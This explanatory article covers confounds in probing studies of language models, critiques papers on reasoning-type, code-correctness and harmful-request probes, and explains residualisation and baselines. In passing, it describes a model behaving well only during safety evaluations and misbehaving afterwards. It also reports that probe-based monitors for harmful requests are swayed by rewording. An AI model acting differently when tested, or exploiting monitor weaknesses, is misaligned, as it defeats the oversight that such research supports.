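# Confounds in probing studies: how metadata, prompt format and token position can produce a probe's score, and how to test for it

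## What does a probe measure, and why can a high score mislead?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the text the network is processing. Activations are the vectors of numbers the network computes at each layer. Training the probe doesn't change the network. When a probe predicts the property well on new examples, researchers often take this as evidence that the network represents the property. Probing takes little compute and works on any model whose activations are accessible. Researchers first used it to study grammar and now also use it to study safety questions, such as whether a model is being deceptive or whether it distinguishes a test from real use.

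Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model recognizes when it is being tested. Developers care about this because a model that behaves well only during tests could pass its safety evaluations and misbehave afterwards. The researcher collects prompts from published evaluations and from ordinary use, trains a probe to separate the two, and gets 90% right. The model may represent something like "this is a test", but if most of the evaluation prompts are multiple-choice questions and few of the ordinary ones are, a probe that detected only the layout would also score well. The layout is then a confound, a feature of the data that correlates with the label and could explain the score even if the model doesn't represent the concept of being tested.

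Probing dates from about 2015, when Arne Köhn and, separately, Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for single words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio introduced the name "linear classifier probe" for their tool for studying a network's intermediate layers. By the time Belinkov reviewed the field in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), critics had questioned its baselines, its choice of classifiers and its tendency to infer causation from correlation.

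### Building a probe

A probe is trained on labelled prompts, for example with y = 1 for evaluation and y = 0 for deployment. Each prompt goes through the model once. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for every token at every layer, so the researcher has to choose a layer and a read-out position. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B for the type of reasoning a question calls for. They trained a separate probe at each layer on the vector at the last input token, which contains 5,120 numbers. The last token is a common choice because these models process text from left to right, so only the vector at the final position can draw on the whole prompt. The alternative is to pool the vectors, usually by averaging over all the tokens. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026)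 tried both methods in *What are They Thinking?*, where they built probes for ambition, envy and two other concepts.

The classifier itself is usually a logistic regression. For an activation h it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the output depends only on how far h lies along it. Most researchers keep the probe this simple on purpose. A more powerful classifier might work out the property for itself from raw ingredients, and its score would then be evidence about the classifier more than about the model. (Control tasks, which give the probe random labels to learn, are one way to measure that danger.)

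Even a linear probe can generally fit its training data perfectly, whatever the labels are, when it has far more weights than examples. Sahoo and colleagues had 5,120 weights and 750 examples. So only the score on held-out examples is worth reporting. Abdelwahab and colleagues used 70% of their data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Sahoo and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn, with a probe trained on the other four.

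There is also a variant that needs no fitting. The difference-of-means direction is the average activation of the positive class minus the average activation of the negative class:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

With a difference-of-means probe, the researcher scores a new example by its position along θ, the difference between the two classes' mean activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recommend this method because logistic regression can tilt away from the direction of interest when another feature's direction overlaps with it, even if that feature varies independently of the label. In their experiments on true and false statements, the difference of means classified about as well as logistic regression, and intervening on the activations along its directions had more effect on the model's answers.

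Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly. Chance accuracy depends on the mix of classes. With two equal classes it is 50%, but with 900 examples of one class and 100 of the other, always guessing the larger class gives 90% accuracy. Many studies therefore report AUROC instead, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance AUROC is 0.5 whatever the mix, and calculating it requires no threshold. Neither measure shows *why* the positives score higher.

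### What the activations contain

The model computes its activations from the prompt, so any difference between two sets of prompts may affect the activations, whether or not the researcher had that difference in mind.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard transformer language models, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. It also gives an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from the activations at all positions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from the same result and treats efficient computation as the remaining difficulty. The theorem guarantees that information about the prompt is present, but not that a linear probe can extract it, since a vector can be unique to its prompt without representing a given feature linearly.

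Surface features can be very easy to decode, though. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe that separated two tasks inside the model Chameleon-7B scored 1.000 at all 32 layers. The paper attributes this to the tasks' different vocabularies, since one task used words such as "left", "right" and "forward". A score like that shows that some feature correlated with the label can be decoded from the activations, but not which feature. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count this among the field's unsolved problems because probes detect correlations, and the model's behaviour may depend on other variables.

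### Decoded, represented, used

Discussions of probing often conflate the claims that a classifier can decode the label, that the model represents the concept, and that the model uses it.

A probe's score measures decoding, which means that a classifier of a stated kind predicts the label better than chance from a given set of activations on a given dataset.

For a model to represent a concept, in the sense that interests most readers of a probing paper, something in its activations has to vary with the concept itself. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) defines a feature as causally derived from a concept if changing the concept, and the input along with it, changes the feature. In the running example, some feature would have to change when a request changed from a test to a genuine one while its layout stayed the same.

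Part of the confusion comes from the word "representation", which scientists apply at several levels of strictness, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) show in *Use and usability*. At the loosest level, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, so a single neuron in the visual cortex can represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture at once. By that standard, the probe in the example has found a representation of multiple-choice layout as much as one of test status. Others define the word more strictly. One of Harding's criteria, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, is that the system uses the information to perform its task.

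Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, propose making claims about linear representation more precise by tying each one to a particular model, location, feature and dataset. On their definition, a model linearly represents a feature on a dataset if some linear map predicts the feature from the activations within a set error. This is an improvement, but it does not remove the confound. If test status and layout coincide throughout the dataset, the same map satisfies the definition for both. Separating them requires a dataset in which they do not always coincide.

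Whether a model uses the information a probe decodes is a separate claim, according to Lee and colleagues, and testing it requires altering the representation and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. It is well documented that probes can decode information a model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (*Probing the Probing Paradigm*, 2020) trained models on tasks for which a grammatical property such as tense made no difference, and probes recovered the property about as well as they did from models that needed it.

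Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of component features. They ranked the features once by alignment with an existing truth probe and once by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The tops of the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Across five runs, deleting 23 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 10.5% of the answers, compared with 5.9% for 23 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. So the features that ranked high only for the probe did affect the model's answers, but much less than their weight in the probe would suggest.

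### The confound as a causal diagram

A diagram of the problem has four boxes: concept, confound, label and activations. An arrow runs from concept to label because the researcher assigns the label according to the concept. The study is about whether a second arrow runs from concept to activations, by way of the prompt's wording. The confound also shapes the prompt, so it has its own arrow to the activations. A line joins concept and confound because of how the dataset was put together. For example, people who write evaluations favour multiple-choice questions because the answers are easy to grade.

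The probe still beats chance without the arrow from concept to activations, because the label correlates with the concept, the concept with the confound, and the confound with the activations. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) uses diagrams of this kind to formalise probing and adds a path from the labels to the probe, which receives them directly during training and may learn the task by itself.

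A confound can change a probe's direction even when the concept is present and easy to read. Kumar and colleagues proved this for the most favourable case, in which the features derived from the concept separate the two classes perfectly. A probe trained to maximise the margin between the classes will still put weight on a correlated feature if that feature separates the examples closest to the boundary, because the extra weight widens the margin. Logistic regression tends towards the same solution on separable data.

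Three kinds of confound recur in the literature. Metadata are facts about an example other than its meaning, such as its source dataset, length or number of answer options, and they correlate with the label whenever researchers collect each class from a different source. Prompt format is the fixed wording and layout around the content, which an evaluation repeats across questions and an ordinary user never types. Token position matters because an activation vector carries a lot of information about the token at its position. When Marks and Tegmark took activations at the last word of a statement instead of the closing full stop, they sometimes found that statements ending in "China" clustered together, whether true or false.

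### How much a cue can earn on its own

It is possible to calculate what a confound is worth. Let m be the cue and y the label. Someone who sees only m does best by guessing, for each value of m, whichever label is most common among the examples with that value. The accuracy of this rule is

Σₘ P(m) × max over y of P(y | m)

where P(m) is the share of examples with that value of the cue, and P(y | m) is the share of those examples that carry label y.

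Take 500 evaluation prompts and 500 deployment prompts, with 90% of the first and 10% of the second in multiple-choice form.

| | Multiple choice | Other layout |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 450 | 50 |
| Deployment | 50 | 450 |

A probe that detects only whether a prompt is multiple-choice would separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with 90% accuracy. Of the 500 multiple-choice prompts, 450 are evaluations, and of the 500 others, 450 are deployment prompts, so the probe would classify 900 of the 1,000 correctly. Its AUROC would also be 0.90. In 81% of random pairs of one evaluation and one deployment prompt, only the evaluation prompt is multiple-choice. In another 18%, the two share a layout, and these ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09.

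The researcher's 90% is therefore no evidence that the model recognises tests. A probe that detected the concept with 90% reliability would score the same, so the result doesn't prove that the probe relied on layout either. A score of 95% would require something besides layout, but that might be another cue, such as length. If m stands for layout and length together, the formula gives a figure at least as high as for layout alone.

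Using the difference of means does not avoid this problem. Suppose that multiple-choice layout adds a fixed vector v to the activation, and that 90% of evaluation prompts and 10% of deployment prompts use this layout. The evaluation average then contains 0.9v and the deployment average 0.1v, so their difference contains 0.8v. If the model has no concept of a test and nothing else separates the classes, the direction is just 0.8v, and the probe that the researcher labels "evaluation awareness" detects only layout.

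Held-out data guard against memorisation, but a random split won't expose the layout confound because it roughly preserves the dataset's proportions. A random test set of 200 of the 1,000 prompts will contain about 100 evaluations, about 90 of them multiple-choice, and about 100 deployment prompts, about 10 of them multiple-choice. The layout rule will score about 90% on this set, as it did in training. Cross-validation repeats the same kind of split, and more data of the same kind only makes the 90% estimate more precise. The rule fails when the proportions change. If half of each class were multiple-choice, it would score 50%, and if the proportions were reversed, it would score 10%.

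*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) shows this happening in probes that predicted a noun's gender or number from the activations of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Probes applied at the noun were close to perfect on the ordinary test set. When the test set included counterfactually altered sentences, accuracy fell in every setting, and markedly for probes that used a token representing the whole sentence.

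In the extreme case, the cue matches the label perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues drew all their "deductive" questions from one benchmark, all their "inductive" ones from another and all their "abductive" ones from a third. The source therefore determines the label, and the formula gives 100%. Their probe also reached 100%, and cross-validation did not reveal the confound because every fold had the same correspondence between source and label.

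## Can a probe score perfectly by recognising which dataset an example came from?

Yes, a probe can do this if each class comes from its own dataset. Researchers often build probing datasets this way because most benchmarks test one skill each. If they want examples of deduction and of another kind of reasoning, they have to take them from two benchmarks with different authors, subject matter and formatting.

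When each label comes from a different benchmark, any feature that distinguishes the benchmarks also predicts the label. Vocabulary usually distinguishes them, and question length or the number of answer options may too. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes the same problem in probes meant to detect whether a model saw a benchmark during training. Braun therefore requires that someone who sees only an item's text cannot guess better than chance which of the two compared sets it came from. Two sets from different websites fail this test, and Braun argues that no statistical method can repair a comparison that fails it.

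A probe that has learned to recognise sources should do badly on new ones. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes of language learners' proficiency did not generalise to other collections of learners' writing, and that they tended to pick up the language and topic of the texts, which correlated with the proficiency scores.

### An experiment on three kinds of reasoning

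Sahoo and colleagues tested the common claim that language models represent different types of reasoning differently. They used the traditional division into deduction (drawing a conclusion that must follow from the premises), induction (generalising from observed cases) and abduction (choosing the best explanation). They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions of each type.

| Label | Benchmark | Content | Options | Model's accuracy |
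|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | A passage and a question about what follows from it | 4 | 73.2% |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | A science question | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abductive | αNLI | Two observations and possible explanations | 2 | 91.2% |

All the questions used the same template and the same instruction to think step by step. This removed some differences between the benchmarks, but αNLI prompts still listed two options instead of four, and many ARC prompts had no separate passage. The subject matter and vocabulary also differed.

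The probe's accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. Even a probe that detects only the source should score low in the early layers, because the template always ends with the same words. The vector at the last token therefore starts out the same for every question, and information about the rest of the prompt reaches it only as the layers combine the tokens. At layer 32 the three classes also formed separate clusters, with less than 1.5% of points falling inside another class's region, but three benchmarks with different content could produce the same separation.

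Sahoo and colleagues then ran four checks for confounds. They first trained a probe to predict the source instead of the reasoning type, and it also scored 100%. This was almost guaranteed, because "deductive" and "LogiQA" are labels for the same 250 questions, so both probes solved the same problem under different class names. They recommend always reporting the two scores together. Comparing them can be informative when source and label disagree on some examples, but here the two always match.

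For the second check, they trained a classifier on the number of answer options alone and reported an accuracy of 33.3%. This figure is puzzling. Two options always mean αNLI, so a classifier can get all 250 abductive questions right. Four options leave a choice between two equally common classes, so it can get half of the other 500 right by always guessing the same one. The best rule therefore scores

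(1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

or 66.7%. Sahoo and colleagues interpret their 33.3% as evidence that option count partly separates the classes, but 33.3% is chance for three equal classes. A classifier would score this if, for instance, the data listed the same option count for every question. Whatever the explanation, option count is worth twice as much as the paper reports.

The third check left out αNLI and compared only the two four-choice benchmarks. The probe was still nearly perfect on these 500 questions, so it can't have relied on option count alone. Vocabulary, style or subject matter could account for the result, as the authors conclude, but so could a real difference between deduction and induction.

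The paper's main conclusion rests on its fourth check, which used regression to remove the source, the option count and the length of the model's response from the activations, and then trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5% for both reasoning type and source. The paper concluded that the separation was "entirely driven by format confounds".

### Why the score had to fall to chance

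This method is called residualisation. Neuroscientists who decode brain scans have used it for years under the name "confound regression", and Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, give the standard formula. Let X be a table with one row per example and one column for each number in the activation, and let C be a table of each example's confound values, with a column of ones for the constant. The researcher estimates how the activations depend on the confound and subtracts the prediction:

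β̂ = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀX

X_res = X − Cβ̂

If the confound is the source dataset, the best prediction of an example's activation is the average activation for its source, so residualising means subtracting that average from the example's activation. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which also penalises large coefficients, but the penalty should make little difference with 250 examples per source.

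Suppose we have six questions, three from LogiQA and three from ARC, and the source of each question determines its label. In model A, one number in the activation depends on the type of reasoning and is high for deduction, while in model B that number doesn't depend on the type of reasoning.

| Source | Label | Model A | Residual | Model B | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | Deductive | 7 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
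| LogiQA | Deductive | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| LogiQA | Deductive | 9 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| ARC | Inductive | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| ARC | Inductive | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| ARC | Inductive | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

In model A, the LogiQA average is 8 and the ARC average is 2. In model B, both are 5. Subtracting each dataset's average leaves the two models with identical residuals. Each residual value occurs once in each class, so no classifier can do better than chance, or three of the six right, on either model, even though model A represents the type of reasoning perfectly and model B doesn't represent it at all.

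The result holds for activations of any size. *Oracle LEACE*, a blog post by the research group EleutherAI, proves that the residuals from regressing activations on a label have zero covariance with that label, so a linear classifier can't use them to predict the label better than chance. With two equal classes, taking the residuals moves each class half of the difference of means towards the other, so their averages coincide. In the reasoning experiment, the source and the label are the same variable, so regressing activations on the source is the same as regressing them on the label.

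So the fall to 33.5% would have happened whether or not Qwen3-14B represents reasoning type. The experiment shows that 100% accuracy on this dataset is no evidence for such a representation, but not that the representation is missing, and the paper's claim that the separation comes entirely from format is stronger than the data support. Snoek and colleagues distinguish "true signal", the variation in the data related to the label but not to the confound, from "confounded signal", which is related to both. When source and label coincide, all the signal is confounded, and residualisation removes all of it.

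Sahoo and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their limitations section, where they write that a regression that includes the source may remove genuine signal along with the format. They suggest removing only option count and response length in future work. That analysis could in principle give a high or a low score, but a high score would still be ambiguous, since vocabulary and subject matter would remain in the activations. Response length is also an odd thing to remove, because the model produces the response. If deductive questions lead it to reason at greater length, subtracting the effect of length removes some of the difference the study is meant to detect.

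The paper contains a better argument elsewhere. Its labels are imperfect, since some ARC questions probably call for deduction or a mixture of reasoning types. A probe that detected reasoning type should disagree with the label on those questions, and this one never did. That suggests it detected the source, but the strength of the argument depends on how many questions are mislabelled, which is unknown because the authors assigned labels by benchmark without classifying individual questions. The argument also applies only to this probe. The model could represent both source and reasoning type, and training a probe on these labels would favour the source because the labels match it exactly.

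Testing whether a probe detects reasoning type requires data in which the reasoning type varies but the source dataset stays the same. The authors propose either creating new benchmarks with a common format for all three types, or training probes for subtypes of reasoning within a single benchmark such as LogiQA.

### Do the model's answers settle the question?

In one of two experiments that don't depend on residualisation, Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three types of reasoning. The description of deduction, for example, mentions premises, syllogisms and conclusions that must be true. They turned both into vectors using the model's last layer and assigned each piece of reasoning to the most similar description. The assigned type matched the benchmark's label 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance, and the researchers took this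 to mean that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks.

According to the paper's methods section, agreement significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its strategy to the task. By that criterion, the 42.5% agreement instead suggests that the model does adapt. With 750 responses, the standard error at chance is about 1.7 percentage points, so 42.5% is more than five standard errors above chance. The effect is small but very unlikely to be luck.

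Even so, it is weak evidence that the model adapts its strategy. An answer to a logic question will probably mention premises and conclusions because the question does, so the benchmark's vocabulary could raise the agreement even if the strategy stays the same. The low overall figure isn't good evidence of a uniform strategy either, because similarity to a descriptive paragraph is a crude measure of how a model reasons. The authors note that it may miss subtle differences.

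The other experiment used steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model writes and observing how the output changes. The authors took the difference between two classes' average activations at layer 32 and added it at every token, on questions that the model had previously got wrong. With this vector, the model answered 40.0% of them correctly. With 20 random vectors of the same size, it answered 31.7% correctly on average. Five of the 20 random vectors did at least as well as the real one, which gives

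p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286

The paper concludes that the separation between the classes plays no functional role in the model's reasoning, but its steering test used at most 15 questions. With 15 questions, 40.0% is six correct answers and 31.7% is between four and five, so the difference is little more than one question. With 20 random vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the real vector would have had to beat all of them to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. A test this small would miss all but a large effect, and the paper acknowledges this in calling for a larger test. The test also measured mainly whether wrong answers became right, and a model could switch from one type of reasoning to another without getting more answers right. However, the paper reports that the rate of switching was "comparable" for real and random vectors.

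The last variant of the experiment added two vectors at once, each pointing towards a different type of reasoning. The model's output became incoherent every time, and random pairs of vectors had the same effect. Because every intervention broke the output, the comparison can't show whether one direction matters more than another.

### When residualisation is informative

Residualisation works better when the confound and the label overlap only partly. In the earlier example of 500 evaluation and 500 deployment prompts, 90% of the evaluations and 10% of the deployment prompts were multiple-choice. Suppose that one number in the activation records test status exactly, with 1 for evaluation and 0 for deployment. Its average is 0.9 among the multiple-choice prompts and 0.1 among the others. Subtracting these averages leaves the following residuals:

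| | Multiple choice | Other layout |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 0.1 (450 prompts) | 0.9 (50 prompts) |
| Deployment | −0.9 (50 prompts) | −0.1 (450 prompts) |

The residuals are still positive for every evaluation prompt and negative for every deployment prompt, so a probe can still separate them perfectly. If the number had recorded only layout, all the residuals would be zero and the probe would perform at chance. This time residualisation does distinguish a model that represents the concept from one that represents only the confound, because 100 prompts break the pattern. Those prompts have by far the largest residuals.

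The subtraction shrinks the difference between the class averages, though, from 1 to 0.36. If the proportions were 99% and 1%, the difference would shrink to about 0.04, and with complete overlap it would be zero. Because real activations are noisy, a smaller difference will usually lower a probe's score, even if the probe never relied on layout. A drop after residualisation is therefore hard to interpret, while a score that stays high is good evidence of something beyond the confound.

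Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern with null-space projection, another removal method, which trains a probe for the unwanted feature, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats both steps. They applied it to classifiers that did not use the unwanted feature. A good method would have left these classifiers unharmed, but this one gradually destroyed the features they needed. In a synthetic dataset, this happened faster when the unwanted feature correlated more strongly with the label. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the classifier ended up guessing at random at every level of correlation except zero.

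Residualisation worked better in Di Cicco (2026). *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* tested whether a probe could predict, before Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had written any code, whether the code would pass its tests. The probe used activations from the last token of the prompt, on a dataset of 444 programming tasks. Prompt length was a confound, since it predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657 by itself. The probe scored 0.881 on the original activations and 0.842 after Di Cicco regressed out length.

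Length can't explain a score of 0.842. Di Cicco trained three non-linear classifiers on length alone, and none beat 0.657, so even if the residuals still contained some trace of length, a probe that relied on it should score no higher than about 0.66. (The next section discusses such baselines.) It is less certain what the probe did detect. It may have recognised hard problems, since the tasks ranged from easy to hard and Di Cicco's regression did not remove difficulty. Recognising hard problems would also predict which ones the model fails.

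*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) provides a less clear example, from probes for specious methodology in OLMo 3.1 32B. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.81 within the subject areas studied. The figure was 0.49, about chance, in one area and 0.94 in another, because the templates had unequal lengths. When the authors removed the activation direction associated with length, the probe's average score on subject areas it had not trained on fell from 0.92 to 0.79. They conclude that the model represents much more than length. That may be right, but the remaining 0.79 is not above what length alone achieved, whereas in Di Cicco's study the remaining score was. The 0.81 was also measured within subject areas and the 0.79 across them, so the two figures don't show how much of the 0.79 length could explain.

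### Fitting the regression

Researchers should estimate the regression on the training examples only and then apply it to the test examples. Snoek and colleagues predicted the gender of 217 people from brain scans while controlling for brain size. When they estimated the regression on the whole dataset before cross-validation, accuracy was very low, in some cases significantly below chance. The problem disappeared when they estimated the regression separately within each training fold.

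The six questions above show how a score can fall below chance. The deductive residuals are −1, 0 and 1, which average zero. If the researcher holds out the question with residual 1, the other two deductive questions average −0.5, while the inductive average is still 0. A difference-of-means probe then learns that deductive questions have lower values and classifies the held-out question as inductive. The same happens for every question whose residual is 1 or −1, so the probe gets four of the six wrong and can only classify the other two at chance. If the researcher estimates the regression without the held-out question, both training averages are exactly zero, so there is no difference between them for the probe to use.

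Snoek and colleagues also tested discarding examples until the confound and the label no longer correlated. They found that this inflated accuracy, because the discarded examples tended to be hard to classify.

The correction is also an estimate, so it adds uncertainty. Braun used a different correction for surface differences between two sets of items and found that it varied more across random splits than the statistical test allowed for. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value of the study's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Di Cicco re-estimated the regression for each of 50 random splits, so the spread of the reported scores includes this variation.

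### When the confound acts non-linearly

Linear regression removes only linear effects. Suppose a number in the activation grows with the square of the prompt's length, so prompts of length 1, 2 and 3 have values of 1, 4 and 9. The best straight line through these points leaves residuals of 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33. If the positive examples are mostly of medium length, a linear probe can pick them out by their low residuals, even though the researcher has regressed out length. Adding the square of length to the regression would fix this example, but researchers rarely know what form the effect takes.

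Regressing out a categorical confound such as the source makes the average activations of the sources equal, but one source's activations may still be more spread out than another's, or their dimensions may be correlated differently. A non-linear classifier can use these differences, although a linear probe mostly can't.

Residualisation can even create differences of this kind. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) studied the extreme case by using the label itself as the confound. A small decision tree predicted which bank customers would take up an offer, with an AUROC of 0.75. Regressing the label out of every feature raised the score to 0.98. The researchers then repeated the test with shuffled features, which contained no information about the label. The tree scored 0.52 before the regression and 0.98 after it, so the regression must have put the label into the data.

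For example, suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.4 in one class and 0.5 in the other. Subtracting each class's average leaves values of −0.4 or 0.6 in the first class and −0.5 or 0.5 in the second. Each of the four values occurs in only one class, so a decision tree can predict the label without error. Activations are not binary, but Hamdan and colleagues also found leakage with continuous features whose distributions were skewed, and the risk grew with the number of features. Estimating the regression on the training folds did not prevent the leakage.

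Leakage also occurred with an ordinary confound. Hamdan and colleagues predicted attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from speech recordings, and the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.91 after they regressed out depression scores, which correlate with the diagnosis. The AUROC was still 0.84 when they shuffled the speech features. They advise researchers to compare scores with and without the correction and to investigate any increase, though they know of no procedure that can definitively rule out leakage. EleutherAI gives a similar warning about training neural networks on residuals.

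Linear models are probably safe from this kind of leakage, which is a reason to keep the probe linear after residualisation. But a linear probe doesn't help when dataset and label overlap completely. On the three reasoning benchmarks, a linear probe trained on the residuals scores at chance, while a decision tree might score close to 100%. Neither score would depend on whether the probed model represents the type of reasoning.

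## Can a classifier that never sees the activations do as well?

A classifier that never sees the activations can often do as well as the probe, or nearly as well. Training one on only the suspected confounds is a simpler check than residualisation, which tries to remove a confound from the activations. If this baseline predicts the labels as well as the probe does, the probe's score by itself is no evidence that the network represents the concept. Di Cicco ran this kind of check by comparing a probe for code correctness with prompt length.

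### Building a metadata-only baseline

The researcher first lists what is known about each example before the model runs, such as its source dataset, input length, number of answer options and, in a conversation or chain of reasoning, the turn or step number. This excludes response length, which is known only afterwards.

The classifier trained on this list should be flexible enough to find any pattern in it. Suppose all the positive examples are between 100 and 200 tokens long, and the negative ones are shorter or longer. A logistic regression on length misses much of this pattern because it can place only one cut-off, while a decision tree can place two and classify every example correctly. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, is a common choice. With a single categorical feature, the researcher can also calculate the best possible accuracy from the table of labels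 and compare the fitted classifier's accuracy with it. That comparison would have exposed the problem with Sahoo and colleagues' option-count classifier.

The baseline should use the same training and test examples as the probe, and related examples should all be in the same set. If a dataset contains four attempts at each maths problem and these are divided between the training and test sets, a classifier can do well by recognising the problem.

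A study should report the difference between the two scores with a 95% confidence interval, which is commonly computed with the bootstrap. The bootstrap draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, and recomputes both scores and their difference. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Both scores tend to rise when a draw contains more easy examples, so the difference usually varies less than it would if each classifier had its own test set. When the examples come in groups, such as attempts at the same problem, the bootstrap should draw whole groups.

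### Classifiers that read the text

Text-only baselines cover more confounds than a metadata-only baseline, which covers only those the researcher thought of. The simplest uses word counts. TF-IDF multiplies each count by a weight, typically log(N/n), where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word, so a word that occurs in every text gets a weight of zero and rarer words get larger weights. Sentence embeddings are vectors that a separate neural network computes for a whole text, and they can capture similarities in meaning between texts that share few words.

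For a fair comparison, the baseline should get the same text that the probed model had processed by the read-out position. If the probe reads activations at the end of a written solution, the baseline's input can include the solution too.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, made this comparison for probes that detect wrong answers. They collected 144,000 solutions to hard maths problems from each of two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion parameters) and trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the final answer was right. The probe was a small transformer that read every step of the solution, much more powerful than a linear probe. The text baseline used eleven features of the written reasoning, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and how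 long the sentences were.

| AUROC on held-out problems | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Gradient boosting on text features | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Logistic regression on the same features | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Probe minus gradient boosting (95% interval) | 0.035 (0.032 to 0.039) | 0.036 (0.032 to 0.040) |

Before evaluating the probes, the researchers decided that a probe would count as using information in the activations only if it beat the strongest baseline by 0.05 AUROC, with an interval that excluded zero. This probe did not meet that standard. Its lead is too consistent to be luck, but a classifier using only eleven simple features achieves most of the probe's performance.

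A researcher who had tried only logistic regression, a weaker baseline, would have concluded that the probe passed. The probe's lead over logistic regression was 0.059 on the smaller model and 0.071 on the larger one, both more than the margin.

Fixing the margin in advance stops researchers from choosing a threshold that suits their result, though any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Another classifier in the same study told two kinds of failure apart, and it beat its strongest baseline by 0.055 on the larger model and 0.049 on the smaller one. It therefore passed on one model and failed on the other, with almost the same lead. The difference and its interval are more informative than the verdict. (The researchers also tried to locate the step where the reasoning went wrong, and there no single probe beat a rule based only on length.)

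### Do equal scores mean the same cue?

Researchers have proposed probes as a cheap way to catch harmful requests to a chatbot. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, first confirmed that such probes do very well on data like their training data. Probes on the last token's activations separated malicious from benign prompts with more than 98% accuracy. The researchers then trained Naive Bayes classifiers on counts of single words and word pairs. Naive Bayes scores each class y by

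log P(y) + Σ log P(word | y)

so it adds up how typical each word is of the class and ignores how the words fit together. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, and was above 95% for most combinations of datasets. Vocabulary alone is therefore almost enough to separate these datasets.

Two classifiers can score the same by different means, so this doesn't show that the probes relied on vocabulary. To find out what the probes learned, Wang and colleagues trained each one on a benign dataset and a malicious dataset, then tested it on three others. On Dolly, a benign dataset, accuracy was between 79% and 95%. On HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only malicious requests, it was between 0% and 43%, so the probes labelled most of these requests benign.

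An accuracy of 0% here comes from a test set with one class and a cut-off chosen on other data, so it does not necessarily mean the probe is worse than guessing. If all the scores had shifted downwards, a probe could miss every malicious request and still rank malicious requests above benign ones. The AUROC on a mixture of new malicious and benign prompts would show whether the cut-off was badly placed or the probe had learned nothing transferable.

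In the next experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in malicious prompts with harmless ones and kept the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions malicious. When GPT-4o reworded these versions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as benign, so they evidently depended heavily on phrasing. They also reacted to alarming vocabulary, labelling 40% to 80% of harmless prompts such as "How to kill a Python process" malicious. The rewording test used only harmless prompts, so it doesn't show whether the probes would still catch a reworded harmful request.

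The researchers did not run Naive Bayes on the new, altered or reworded prompts, so we don't know whether it would have made the same mistakes. The results also don't show that the models lack a concept of harm. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each dataset. These models could evidently identify harmful requests, but the probes had easier features to use in their training data.

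### What the activations add to the baseline

A more direct way to find out whether the activations contain something the baseline lacks is to train a classifier on both. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed this as a replacement for subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's. If B stands for the baseline features and h for the activation, the gain is

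Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

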